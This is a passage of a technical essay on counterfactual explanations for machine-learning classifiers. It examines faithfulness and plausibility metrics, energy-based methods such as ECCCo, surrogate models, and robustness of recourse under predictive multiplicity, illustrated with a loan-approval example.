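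For example, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *CountARFactuals*, explained a classifier that rates coffee beans as good or bad. For a bad Taiwanese coffee grown at 800 metres, one counterfactual moved the farm to Colombia, raised it to 1,736 metres and changed the variety from Typica to Caturra, among other changes. Caturra was the most common Colombian variety in the data, so the combination makes sense. But another counterfactual changed only the altitude, to 953 metres, and the classifier rated that coffee good too. The change of variety therefore probably reflects what Colombian farms grow more than how the classifier works.

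Using a generator doesn't guarantee realistic counterfactuals either. For one credit card customer, REVISE proposed a counterfactual in which the most recent bill was 2,060 but the largest bill over the last six months was 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out themselves.

### Two distributions for the same class

Altmeyer and colleagues separate realism from faithfulness by asking which distribution a counterfactual could have come from:

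| Property | Definition | For the digit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | $x'\sim p(x\mid y^+)$ | x′ could be a draw from the 7s that people write |
| Faithful | $x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$ | x′ could be a draw from the 7s as the classifier has learned them |

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters. If the classifier has learned what real 7s look like, the two distributions agree and a counterfactual can be both realistic and faithful. If it has learned unrealistic features instead, a faithful counterfactual should show them.

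The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier has no obvious distribution over inputs. It estimates how likely an image is to be a 7, not how common that image is among 7s. Altmeyer and colleagues obtain a distribution using an idea from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. For each class y, a neural classifier computes a number called a logit, $f_y(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

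$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Grathwohl and colleagues use the same logits to define an energy, $E(x\mid y)=-f_y(x)$, and set $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ proportional to $e^{-E(x\mid y)}$, so inputs with lower energy are more probable.

Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for a large network, but Langevin dynamics can draw approximate samples from it. The procedure starts from a random input and repeats the step

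$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x_j\mid y^+)+\text{noise of variance }\alpha.$$

The gradient moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the nearest low point. With many small steps, the samples follow the intended distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues took 500 steps and, like many others, set the step size and the noise separately. With their step size of 2, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they used 0.01. Noise this weak does little to counter the gradient, so their samples probably lie near low points of the energy rather than being typical draws from the distribution.

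The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these samples:

$$\mathrm{unfaith}(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{dist}(x',\hat x_i)$$

Implausibility is the same average, computed with real training examples of the target class instead of the samples. On the real datasets, n was only 10, although Altmeyer and colleagues report that using more samples made no substantial difference.

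Average distance is a crude test of whether a point belongs to a distribution. If half of the lender's approved customers earn 50 and the other half earn 150, an income of 100 is an average of 50 away from them. An income of 50 is also an average of 50 away, because half the customers are at distance 0 and half at distance 100. An income of 100, which none of these customers has, therefore scores as well as an income of 50, which half of them have.

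### Searching for low energy

ECCCo, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, does not use a generator. It changes the input directly to minimise a sum of four terms:

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual loss for missing the desired class and the usual penalty for distance. The third lowers the energy, which moves x′ towards inputs that are likely under the classifier's own distribution. The fourth penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction.

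Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single predicted class. For each of some labelled cases that weren't used in training, it records 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If 90% of these numbers are at most 0.8, the set for a new input contains every class with probability at least 0.2. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for a 7, 0.40 for a 9 and 0.05 for a 1 would get the set {7, 9}. Over many new cases from the same source, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct class. ECCCo uses a smooth version of the set's size as its penalty Ω, so the search avoids inputs that could belong to several classes. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the counterfactuals, because they are artificial and don't come from the same source as the labelled cases.

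### How much ECCCo gains

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. The table gives unfaithfulness, then implausibility, and lower is better for both. California Housing is a tabular dataset. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. A joint energy model (JEM) is a classifier that also learns to generate realistic inputs. ECCCo+ restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

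| Method | Housing, ordinary ensemble | Housing, JEM ensemble | MNIST, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 0.243 / 0.420 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 0.246 / 0.306 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 0.248 / 0.301 |
| Schut | 4.00 / 1.15 | 1.59 / 1.10 | 0.247 / 0.303 |
| Wachter | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 | 0.247 / 0.344 |

On the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 9% less unfaithful than those of Wachter's method but 72% more implausible. REVISE reduced unfaithfulness by only 2% but halved implausibility. On MNIST, the methods' unfaithfulness scores differed only in the third decimal place, and with a larger network, LeNet-5, ECCCo and REVISE tied at 0.248. ECCCo also did badly on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. With a JEM, its unfaithfulness there was 0.69, compared with 0.70 for Wachter's method and 0.32 for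 REVISE. However, only about half of each method's counterfactuals were valid in that test.

The results for the JEM ensemble best support the theory that realism and faithfulness coincide for a classifier that has learned realistic classes. The ensemble had learned to model the data, and REVISE's counterfactuals were as faithful to this classifier as ECCCo's.

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations of the data. They say that the poor plausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals for the ordinary ensemble "seems to faithfully represent what the model has learned". But the search could also be responsible, since they report that it sometimes overshoots when lowering the energy. Because either the classifier or the search could produce an implausible counterfactual, such a result isn't good evidence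 that the classifier has learned implausible explanations.

The comparison also favours ECCCo because ECCCo lowers the energy and the metric measures the distance to samples with low energy. Without the energy term, ECCCo's unfaithfulness on the ordinary ensemble was 4.03, about the same as Wachter's. Without the conformal term it was 3.70, so almost all of the gain came from minimising the quantity behind the metric. An earlier version minimised the metric itself. Its counterfactuals were very faithful by that metric but did poorly on plausibility, and Altmeyer and colleagues dropped it. A more independent test would use a classifier known to rely on a particular cue, such as the image classifiers that Bender and colleagues trained to rely on a background, and check whether ECCCo changes that cue.

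### Measures of realism disagree

The implausibility figures also depend on the measure. Dandl and colleagues compared two measures on artificial data, where they knew the true probability of every input. One was the distance to the nearest real example. The other used decision trees, trained to tell real cases from synthetic ones, to estimate how densely real examples fill the surrounding region. The density estimate had a typical rank correlation of 0.84 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.69 for the nearest-example distance. A point can be close to one example at the edge of a cluster and still lie in an empty gap, and a search that also minimises the distance from x tends to find such points. Dandl and colleagues proposed the density estimate themselves, but the true probabilities they tested it against did not depend on either measure.

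No such standard exists for images. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues compared five methods on MNIST in *Does Target Class Matter?*, and the ranking depended on the measure. IM1 measures whether an autoencoder trained on the target class reconstructs the counterfactual better than one trained on the original class. alibi-Proto-CF, which steers towards a typical example of the target class, had the best average IM1, 1.08, while the others scored between 1.60 and 3.46. The same method came last on IM2, which measures whether the target-class autoencoder agrees with one trained on all classes. It scored 0.253, and the others scored 0.111 or less.

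It also came last on Moran's I, a statistic from geography that Kareem and colleagues used to measure whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. In one image, it had produced a checkerboard pattern in a corner. Averages can also mislead when they leave out failures. PIECE had the best average IM2 score, but it produced counterfactuals for only 27% of the digit changes it attempted.

Dandl and colleagues also question whether counterfactuals should always be realistic. If a classifier would change its decision only for an input unlike anything in the data, a faithful explanation may have to show such an input.

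### Identical predictions, different energies

The energy has a deeper problem than the choice of metric. Take any function h(x) and add its value to every logit. The softmax probabilities don't change, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_y(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+h(x)}}=\frac{e^{h(x)}\,e^{f_y(x)}}{e^{h(x)}\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}=p(y\mid x)$$

But the energy changes from $-f_y(x)$ to $-f_y(x)-h(x)$, which changes the distribution $p_\theta(x\mid y)$. The new distribution for the desired class can be almost anything. Setting $h(x)=\log q(x)-f_{y^+}(x)$ makes it equal to a chosen distribution $q$, because the desired class then has the logit $\log q(x)$. The classifier still gives every input the same class probabilities as before.

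To see how this affects an explanation, suppose the lender computes two logits for people in postcode B, the score minus 40 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with a score of 40 then has a 50% probability of approval. If incomes go up to 200 and debts range from 0 to 100, the richest applicants without debts have the lowest energies for approval, so samples cluster around an income of 199 and a debt of 2.

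Now add a function to both logits so that the one for approval becomes

$$-\tfrac12(\text{income}-45)^2-\tfrac12(\text{debt}-5)^2.$$

Samples for approval now cluster around an income of 45 and a debt of 5. The last row of the table gives the result of an ECCCo search that can change only the refused applicant's income. The search uses weights of 0.1 on distance and 0.2 on energy, with no conformal term.

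| | Original logits | Shifted logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval with an income of 42 and a debt of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Typical sample for "approved" | Income 199, debt 2 | Income 45, debt 5 |
| Unfaithfulness of the income of 42 | About 157 | About 3.3 |
| Income that the search returns | 200 | 44.8 |

The two versions of the lender treat every applicant identically, yet the income of 42 is extremely unfaithful to one and fairly faithful to the other. With the original logits, the energy term, which favours low energy, always outweighs the distance penalty, so the search stops only at the highest income allowed. Restoring the conformal term would not remove the difference between the versions, because that term depends only on the probabilities, which are the same for both.

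Shifting the logits of a real network is also easy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) added the same vector to the output weights of all ten classes in a simulated classifier, transformed its internal features, and adjusted the weights to match. Across 100 versions and 1,000 inputs, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that the softmax output stays the same only if every logit changes by the same amount. The probabilities therefore determine the logits except for this common shift.

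An auditor with only query access cannot detect the shift, even if each query returns exact probabilities for every class. The gradients of those probabilities would not help either, because the shift does not change them. The metric needs the gradients of the logits. The metric also conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's Model Assumption, under which two classifiers that differ only by this shift should get the same explanation.

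### What the energy can still show

Grathwohl and colleagues deliberately train the common shift, which they call an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". Ordinary training optimizes only a classifier's probabilities, so the shift is a by-product of the network's design, its initial weights and the course of training. A JEM's training also lowers the energy of real inputs and raises the energy of generated ones, so the shift carries information about which inputs are common. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type, and it could also generate images of each class. It is reasonable to describe the energy of such a model as "what the classifier has learned about the data". However, most deployed classifiers are not JEMs, and Altmeyer and colleagues found JEMs significantly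 harder to train.

In an ordinary network, a shift common to all the logits cancels before the network reaches a decision, so it is hard to see how the shift could be part of how the network decides. The logits are still arguably facts about the network, just as a stored table is a fact about the lender that looks up its answers, and an engineer with full access might want an explanation that reflects them.

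Another response is to fix the shift by convention. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, centres the logits to average zero. If Altmeyer and colleagues' metric did the same, classifiers with identical probabilities would have identical energies, and anyone who could query the probabilities could calculate the energies. But other conventions are just as natural and give different samples. For the lender, centred logits give samples with an average income of 198 and an average debt of 4, while using log probabilities as logits spreads the samples evenly over nearly all approved applicants, with an average income of about 132 and an average debt of about 47. Either convention would also discard what a JEM has learned about its inputs.

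Other researchers look for faithfulness in the classifier's internal features. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that counterfactuals from separate generators do not follow the classifier's boundaries. Their method takes the features that feed the classifier's last layer and moves them straight across the boundary between two classes. That boundary depends only on the difference between the two classes' weights, so a shift common to both has no effect on it. But which direction counts as straight across depends on how one measures distances between features, and the transformations in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* can change those distances without changing any prediction.

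The new features also have to be turned back into a picture, which again requires a generator. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained their generator to keep its output close to the original image, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the class, so they had to replace that part of the training. Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, call their counterfactuals faithful because they alter the classifier's internal filters instead of the image's pixels. They also use a decoder to show the result, but they trained it on unaltered filters, so its pictures of altered ones may be unreliable.

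### Changing the classifier instead of the explanation

Altmeyer and other researchers later changed the classifier instead of the explanation method. *Counterfactual Training* trains classifiers so that faithful counterfactuals become realistic. During training, the program searches for counterfactuals of the current classifier and compares each one with a real example of the target class. It then adjusts the classifier to lower the energy of the real example and raise the energy of the counterfactual. Training therefore depends on the energy as well as the probabilities, which gives the common shift a meaning, as in a JEM.

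The experiments compared the new classifiers with ordinarily trained ones on nine datasets. They produced the counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal term, on the grounds that faithfulness depends mainly on the energy. The counterfactuals' average distance from real examples fell by 59% on concentric circles and by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets. It hardly changed on the fourth, census records, where many features are categorical and the search found few valid counterfactuals to train on.

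A second measure avoids the problem with average distances by comparing the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. By this measure, the census counterfactuals improved by 34%. On MNIST, the average distance improved by 6% while the second measure worsened by 70%, but the standard error of the 70% figure was 218 percentage points, too large to tell whether the counterfactuals got better or worse by this measure.

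The training can also make a classifier rely less on features that people cannot change, such as age. With such features fixed, the distance to a valid counterfactual fell by 18% on average, but it rose by 18% on credit card default data and by 35% on MNIST.

This approach is promising for an owner willing to retrain, but the better counterfactuals explain the new classifier, not the old one's decisions. An outsider with only black-box access cannot retrain the classifier.

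### Realistic images from queries alone

Most methods that create counterfactual images with diffusion models also need the classifier's gradients, and many filter those gradients to keep the image realistic. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) steers the image with a second classifier that resists adversarial changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) removes gradients that conflict with what the diffusion model has learned about the class. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses no second classifier, but it prunes the gradients and limits changes to regions that other explanation methods highlight. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the gradients to decide which parts of the image to edit. Filtering suppresses noise, but if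 Ilyas and colleagues are right that classifiers rely on patterns people cannot see, it can also suppress evidence of what the classifier uses.

A few methods need only queries. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) works from a classifier's inputs and outputs, with a diffusion model that generates images from text. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, note that it also assumes access to the classifier's training data, which their own method does not. Their method uses a diffusion autoencoder, which stores the main content of an image in a code of typically 512 numbers and the fine details separately:

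1. It encodes one image and makes many slightly different versions of the code.
2. It decodes each version, runs the classifier on the resulting picture, and measures how different the picture looks from the original.
3. It trains a small network to predict both results from the code. This network is a surrogate whose gradients are available.
4. It uses the small network's gradient as a direction in which to change the code.
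5. It moves the original code along this direction in even steps, runs the classifier at each step, and keeps the best result.

The method needs scores because labels alone would give the small network too little information about small changes. Sobieski and Biecek found that a direction learned from a single image can flip the classifier's decisions across a whole dataset. This is much better evidence of a general pattern than one valid counterfactual, because an isolated pocket of the input space would not affect so many different images.

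But the direction lies in the autoencoder's code. If smiling and raised cheeks go together in its training photographs, one direction may change both, and the flipped decisions won't show which of them the classifier used. A classifier might also depend on a detail that the code doesn't store, which no direction would reveal. *UNBOX* (2026), which also needs only output probabilities, describes in words what a classifier associates with each class. It relies on a language model and a diffusion model, so it can find only what those models can describe and draw.

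Further queries can separate some of the generator's changes from those needed to flip the classifier's decision. An auditor can restore the original cheeks in the changed photograph, keep the smile, and run the classifier again. If the decision stays flipped, the change to the cheeks was not needed. She can also run the method on a second classifier that she knows decides differently, such as one she has trained to detect glasses. If the method changes the same things for both classifiers, those changes probably come from the generator.

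## Explaining a classifier that cannot be queried

Every check on a generator's contribution takes another query to the classifier. A bank that pays for each query can afford only a few, and someone who has only a record of past decisions can't make any. Both can still train a surrogate of the classifier and search it for counterfactuals as often as they like. The counterfactuals they find will change the surrogate's decision but may not change the classifier's.

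### Counterfactuals from a decision tree

LORE, one of the search methods that Laugel and colleagues tested for unjustified counterfactuals, works this way. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed it to imitate the classifier only around one input x, where the decision boundary is probably simpler than it is overall:

1. It makes 500 copies of x and alters them over ten generations. In each generation it keeps the fittest, swaps some feature values between pairs and replaces others at random. The fitness of an altered input z is

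$$\mathbb{1}[f(z)=f(x)]+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-\mathbb{1}[z=x],$$

where each 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The fittest inputs are close to x, different from it and in the same class.

2. It repeats this with the first term reversed, which gives 500 nearby inputs in the other class.
3. It trains a decision tree on these 1,000 inputs and the classifier's answers.
4. It follows x down the tree. The conditions along the path form a rule that explains the decision.
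5. It finds every end point of the tree with the other class, counts the conditions that x fails on the way there, and keeps the end points with the fewest.
6. It changes each failing feature just enough to meet its condition, which gives the counterfactual.

In one example, a lender refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree refuses clerks aged 25 or under whose income is at most 900. Four of its end points grant the loan. The clerk fails only one condition for two of them, where one requires an income above 900 and the other a different job. The remaining two also require him to be over 25, so LORE discards them.

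The first two steps take about 10,000 queries. Guidotti and colleagues assume that queries are unlimited, as they might be in a court case or when a company tests its own product. But LORE doesn't query the classifier again after building the tree, so it never checks its counterfactuals. Someone without query access could train a tree on past decisions and follow the last three steps.

Guidotti and colleagues measured how well the tree agreed with the classifier and averaged the results over three datasets and several types of classifier. The figures for groups of inputs are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the other two figures are proportions.

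| Where the tree and the classifier were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Inputs used to train the tree | 0.993 |
| The original input | 0.962 |
| Inputs covered by the rule for the decision | 0.959 |
| Inputs covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| The counterfactual itself | 0.588 |

The tree matched the classifier almost perfectly on the inputs used to train the tree, but the classifier rejected about 41% of the tree's counterfactuals. Four simpler ways of choosing the training inputs did worse, and even with the best of them the classifier rejected about 50%.

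### Why the search finds the surrogate's mistakes

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, define the fidelity of a surrogate S as its average agreement with the classifier over a reference set of inputs X:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(S)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}[S(x)=f(x)]$$

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports a surrogate that reached a fidelity of about 93% on census records after 1,000 queries, each of which also returned a counterfactual. The share of such a surrogate's counterfactuals that are valid is probably lower, because fidelity is measured on ordinary inputs, most of which lie far from the boundary, where any reasonable surrogate is right. The search for counterfactuals returns inputs on the surrogate's boundary, where mistakes are most common.

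Two surrogates with the same average fidelity can differ completely in the validity of their counterfactuals, even with a single feature. Suppose everyone in postcode B has a debt of 4, so the lender approves incomes of 42 or more. One surrogate has learned a threshold of 39, and 7% of customers earn between 39 and 42. Another has learned a threshold of 45, and 7% earn between 42 and 45. Both surrogates have a fidelity of 93%. The first gives everyone it refuses a counterfactual income of 39, which the lender would also refuse, so its validity is 0%. The second gives a counterfactual income of 45, which is more than necessary but which the lender would always approve, so its validity is 100%.

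With more features, the search tends to favour the first kind of mistake. Suppose an applicant has five equally difficult routes to a loan, and the surrogate is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the difficulty of each. The search picks the route that looks easiest, which will be one the surrogate has underestimated unless it has overestimated all five, a 1-in-32 chance. About 97% of the counterfactuals will therefore stop short of the real boundary, although only half of the surrogate's estimates are too low.

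One query to the real classifier reveals such a mistake. The lender refuses an income of 39, so the first surrogate's counterfactual is invalid. It approves an income of 45, so the second surrogate's is valid, though perhaps not minimal. To find the smallest sufficient income in whole thousands, the refused applicant, who earns 38, would need three more queries if she knew there was a single threshold, and up to six if she didn't. If queries are limited, it makes sense to use them to test proposed counterfactuals and retrain the surrogate after each failure, so that each refusal corrects the surrogate where the search last went wrong.

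### What past decisions can guarantee

Without any queries, even a surrogate that reproduces every known decision may be wrong about the next one. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example with two yes/no features. In terms of loans, the classifier approves an applicant if exactly one answer is "yes". The record contains a refusal for "no, no" and an approval for "no, yes", so a "no" to the second question seems to guarantee a refusal. Adding the approval for "yes, no" to the record refutes this.

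A counterfactual is certain only if every classifier that fits the record would approve it, so certainty depends on the class of classifiers considered. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that rich classes of functions can fit any finite set of points. For such a class, the decision at one counterfactual reveals nothing about any other input, unless the counterfactual is known to be the nearest one.

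Suppose the refused applicant has obtained these decisions about people in postcode B, including her own, and knows that the same classifier made all of them.

| Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 4 | Refused |
| 52 | 28 | Refused |
| 48 | 12 | Approved |
| 60 | 30 | Approved |

The next table gives the nearest counterfactual that the record guarantees under each of four assumptions about the classifier. The distances use deviations of 8 for income and 4 for debt, as before. Her true nearest counterfactual, an income of 42, is at a distance of 0.25.

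| What she assumes about the classifier | Nearest guaranteed counterfactual | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| It compares income minus half of debt with an unknown threshold | Income 44, debt 4 | 0.375 |
| It separates approvals from refusals with one straight line | Income 46, debt 4 | 0.5 |
| More income or less debt never hurts | Income 48, debt 4 | 0.625 |
| Nothing | Income 48, debt 12 | 1.625 |

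In the first row, the highest refused score is 38 and the lowest approved score is 42. The threshold could be as high as 42, so she needs an income of 44 to be sure of approval. In the second row, the weight on debt is also unknown. A lender that subtracted 0.3 times the debt from income and required at least 44.4 would have made the same four decisions, but it would refuse her at an income of 45. An income of 46 is enough for every straight line that fits the decisions. In the third row, she can be sure of approval only if she is at least as well off as someone who was approved, so she has to match that applicant's income of 48.

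With no assumptions about the classifier, the only certain counterfactuals are the recorded approvals. The nearest is 6.5 times as far away as the true one, and to match it, she would have to triple her debt. If the record held only refusals, no counterfactual would be certain, because a classifier that refuses everyone would fit the record.

An income of 42 is a true counterfactual, but the record can't establish that under any of these assumptions. If the record also included an approval for someone with an income of 43 and a debt of 6, the guaranteed income in the third row would fall from 48 to 43. But no number of cases from postcode B would show that moving to postcode A guarantees a loan.

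### Equally accurate models that disagree

Real classifiers rarely fit a record perfectly, but there are usually many that fit it about equally well. These models often make different decisions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. So someone who trains a surrogate on past decisions gets one of many possible surrogates, and a lender who retrains its own model on almost the same data may start refusing people the old model would have approved.

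Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, generated counterfactuals for a linear model or a random forest on two credit datasets, then tested whether they remained valid on other models with similar error rates. Two of the three search methods looked for small changes, while the third used an autoencoder to keep its counterfactuals close to real cases. The autoencoder's counterfactuals remained valid more often on almost all the models, but they required larger changes.

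One person's results suggest why. He had paid three bills 30 to 59 days late and four over 90 days late. A method that looked for small changes produced a counterfactual with only two payments 30 to 59 days late, but added two that were 60 to 89 days late. One linear model would approve this record, but it makes little sense as advice. The autoencoder's counterfactual had no late payments and a slightly higher income. Most models that predict repayment well will probably approve a record of paying on time, whereas approval of the other counterfactual depended on one model's exact weights.

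Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, separated two costs of multiplicity. One is that some models are harder to satisfy than others, and the other is that a single change has to satisfy all of them. On German credit data with 24 linear models, he limited the size of the change to 2, measured as straight-line distance after putting the features on a common scale:

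- For an average model, 92.5% of people had some valid change within the limit.
- For 64.4% of people, every model had a valid change within the limit, although it could be a different change for each model.
- For 57.2% of people, one change satisfied all 24 models.

Most of the loss therefore came from the strictest models, and requiring one change to work for every model lowered the success rate by only another 7 percentage points. Raising the limit to 5 brought the success rate to 99.7%. But a larger limit doesn't always help, because the regions where different models give the desired outcome may not overlap at all. With five decision trees trained to predict reoffending, the success rate was still only 78.5% at a limit of 10.

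### Searching for a change that many models accept

Jabbari looks for the change that does best on whichever model in a set H is least favourable to it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{h\in H}\ \ell\big(h(x'),1\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\delta$$

Here ℓ is the loss for falling short of an approval, c is the cost of the change and δ is the limit. His algorithm starts with equal weights on all the models and finds the best change for their weighted average. It then increases the weights of the models on which this change performs worst, and repeats. The models can be of different types, such as linear models and neural networks.

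A change that satisfies every model in the set may still fail on a model outside it. In one experiment, Jabbari found the smallest changes that 12 neural networks all accepted, then tried them on 50 more networks trained on the same data. Across six datasets, at most 2% of these changes satisfied all 50 networks. These changes have no margin, because each lies on the boundary of at least one of the 12 networks. His own algorithm uses the whole limit to build up a margin, and it usually did much better. On one credit dataset, however, every change satisfied all 24 linear models the algorithm had used, but none satisfied all 50 unseen models.

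Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, try to cover the unseen models as well. They consider every model whose training loss is within ε of the lowest possible, which amounts to replacing "fits every decision" with "fits almost as well as the best model". For a linear model, they approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best weights θ. A counterfactual x′ is valid for the whole ellipsoid if

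$$\theta^{\top}x'-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x'^{\top}H^{-1}x'}\ \ge\ t,$$

where t is the threshold. H is now a matrix that measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. The square root is the most that any model in the ellipsoid could take off the score. It is large for inputs whose scores depend on weights that the data barely constrain.

Suppose a model has one feature, with a best weight of 1, H equal to 4 and a threshold of 1.8. If ε is 0.02, the weight could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, so x′ has to be 2 instead of 1.8. If ε is 0.08, the weight could be as low as 0.8, and x′ has to be 2.25. Turbal and colleagues prove that the distance grows with ε for linear models, apart from some special cases. For neural networks, they vary only the weights of the last layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that has learned different internal features.

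### A guarantee and its assumptions

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, aim to predict whether a counterfactual will survive when the owner replaces the model. They draw k random points x₁, …, x_k around x′, with standard deviation σ, and calculate its stability from the original model's scores:

$$R(x')=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(f(x_i)-\gamma\,\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\Big)$$

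A counterfactual is stable if the model gives high scores to everything around it. The second term allows for how much a new model's score could change between x′ and each sampled point. If F is the new model, then

$$\Pr\big(F(x')\ge R(x')-\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{8(\gamma_f+\gamma)^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If R(x′) − ε is at least 0.5, the new model will therefore approve x′ with high probability. The approach assumes the following:

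- At every input, the average score over all possible new models equals the original score.
- The original model's score changes by at most γ_f per unit of distance, and a new model's by at most γ.
- The scores of realistic inputs vary little between models.
- Averaged over the area around x′, no new model's score differs from the original by as much as a fixed amount, which must be less than half of ε.

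The conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption. If the sampled points are very close to x′, this amounts to assuming that no new model changes the score of x′ by more than ε/2, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. The probability in the theorem mainly covers the chance of an unlucky draw of the k points, which more queries can reduce. It doesn't measure how likely the lender is to make a large change to its model.

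Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Hamman and colleagues also prove that, for any counterfactual, some model rejects it but gives the same output as the original model almost everywhere else. The same problem arose in proving minimality.

The guarantee is also hard to use in practice. In the experiments, σ was 0.1, and one dataset had 40 features scaled from 0 to 1. If γ were 1, the second term would average about 0.63, so R(x′) could not exceed about 0.37 even if every nearby input had a perfect score. Hamman and colleagues therefore replaced γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ with the observed difference |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)|. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to this version.

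T-Rex, a method that moves counterfactuals to more stable positions, worked well across 50 retrainings of the network from different random weights. The table compares the nearest counterfactuals with those T-Rex had moved. Distances are sums of absolute changes.

| Data | Still valid: nearest | Still valid: T-Rex | Distance: nearest | Distance: T-Rex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 38.8% | 98.2% | 0.40 | 1.02 |
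| German credit | 58.8% | 98.0% | 1.42 | 4.81 |
| Fetal heart traces | 74.6% | 100% | 0.21 | 1.11 |

How many counterfactuals are robust depends heavily on how the model changes. Turbal and colleagues tested a version of T-Rex that picks its counterfactuals from real cases, and counted a counterfactual as robust only if every model in a set accepted it. On credit data from the company FICO, 83% were robust to retraining. Only 1% were robust when the new models came from randomly disturbing the original network's weights, and 0% when the weights were disturbed deliberately. All of ElliCE's counterfactuals were robust in all three tests, but they were further from the original inputs, at distances of 3.5 to 5.1 compared with 2.8 to 3.1 for T-Rex. Some of ElliCE's advantage is expected, because it is designed for sets of models with nearly the lowest loss, and the tests used such sets.

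All of this is easier for the classifier's owner than for an outsider. T-Rex needs the original model's scores, and ElliCE needs its training data. Someone with only a record of decisions can train a set of models on it and look for a change that produces an approval from every model. This is probably the best available evidence that the change would also lead to approval by the lender. But the evidence is reliable only if the lender's classifier resembles the models in the set, and the outsider can't confirm that from the record alone.

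### Advice for next time and the reason for the last decision

Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between using a counterfactual to explain a model's decision boundary near one person and using it to tell that person what to do. The case for robustness is strong for the second use. If the applicant aims for an income of exactly 42 and the lender retrains its model in the meantime, a small shift in the threshold could waste her effort.

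Robust advice can also call for larger changes than necessary. On the German credit data, the stable counterfactuals were more than three times as far away as the nearest ones. An applicant who believes she needs an income of 48 may not reapply when she reaches 43, even though the lender would approve her. Some people will be able to make the nearest change but not the robust one.

A robust counterfactual is weaker as an explanation of the refusal. Turbal and colleagues call their counterfactuals "faithful", but they mean that the counterfactuals remain valid whichever model in the set the lender chose. If the applicant would have received the same explanation from any of 24 classifiers, it can't show what was particular to the one that refused her. It describes what the models have in common, which is mostly a pattern in the data.

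A defender of robustness can reply that the behavior the models share is worth knowing, and that the rest of a model's behavior may be quirks like the pocket of approvals at an income of 39. This is a good reason to prefer the robust counterfactual as advice or as an account of what predicts repayment. It is less convincing if the applicant wants to contest a decision that such a quirk may have determined.

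The conflict is sharpest for an applicant whom the lender's classifier rejects but most equally accurate models would approve. The most important fact about her rejection is that it depended on the lender's choice of model. If she is instead given a change that every model accepts, she learns how to satisfy the few strict models, as if the problem lay in her finances. Jabbari's experiments leave out such applicants because he generated recourse only for people whom at least half of the models rejected.

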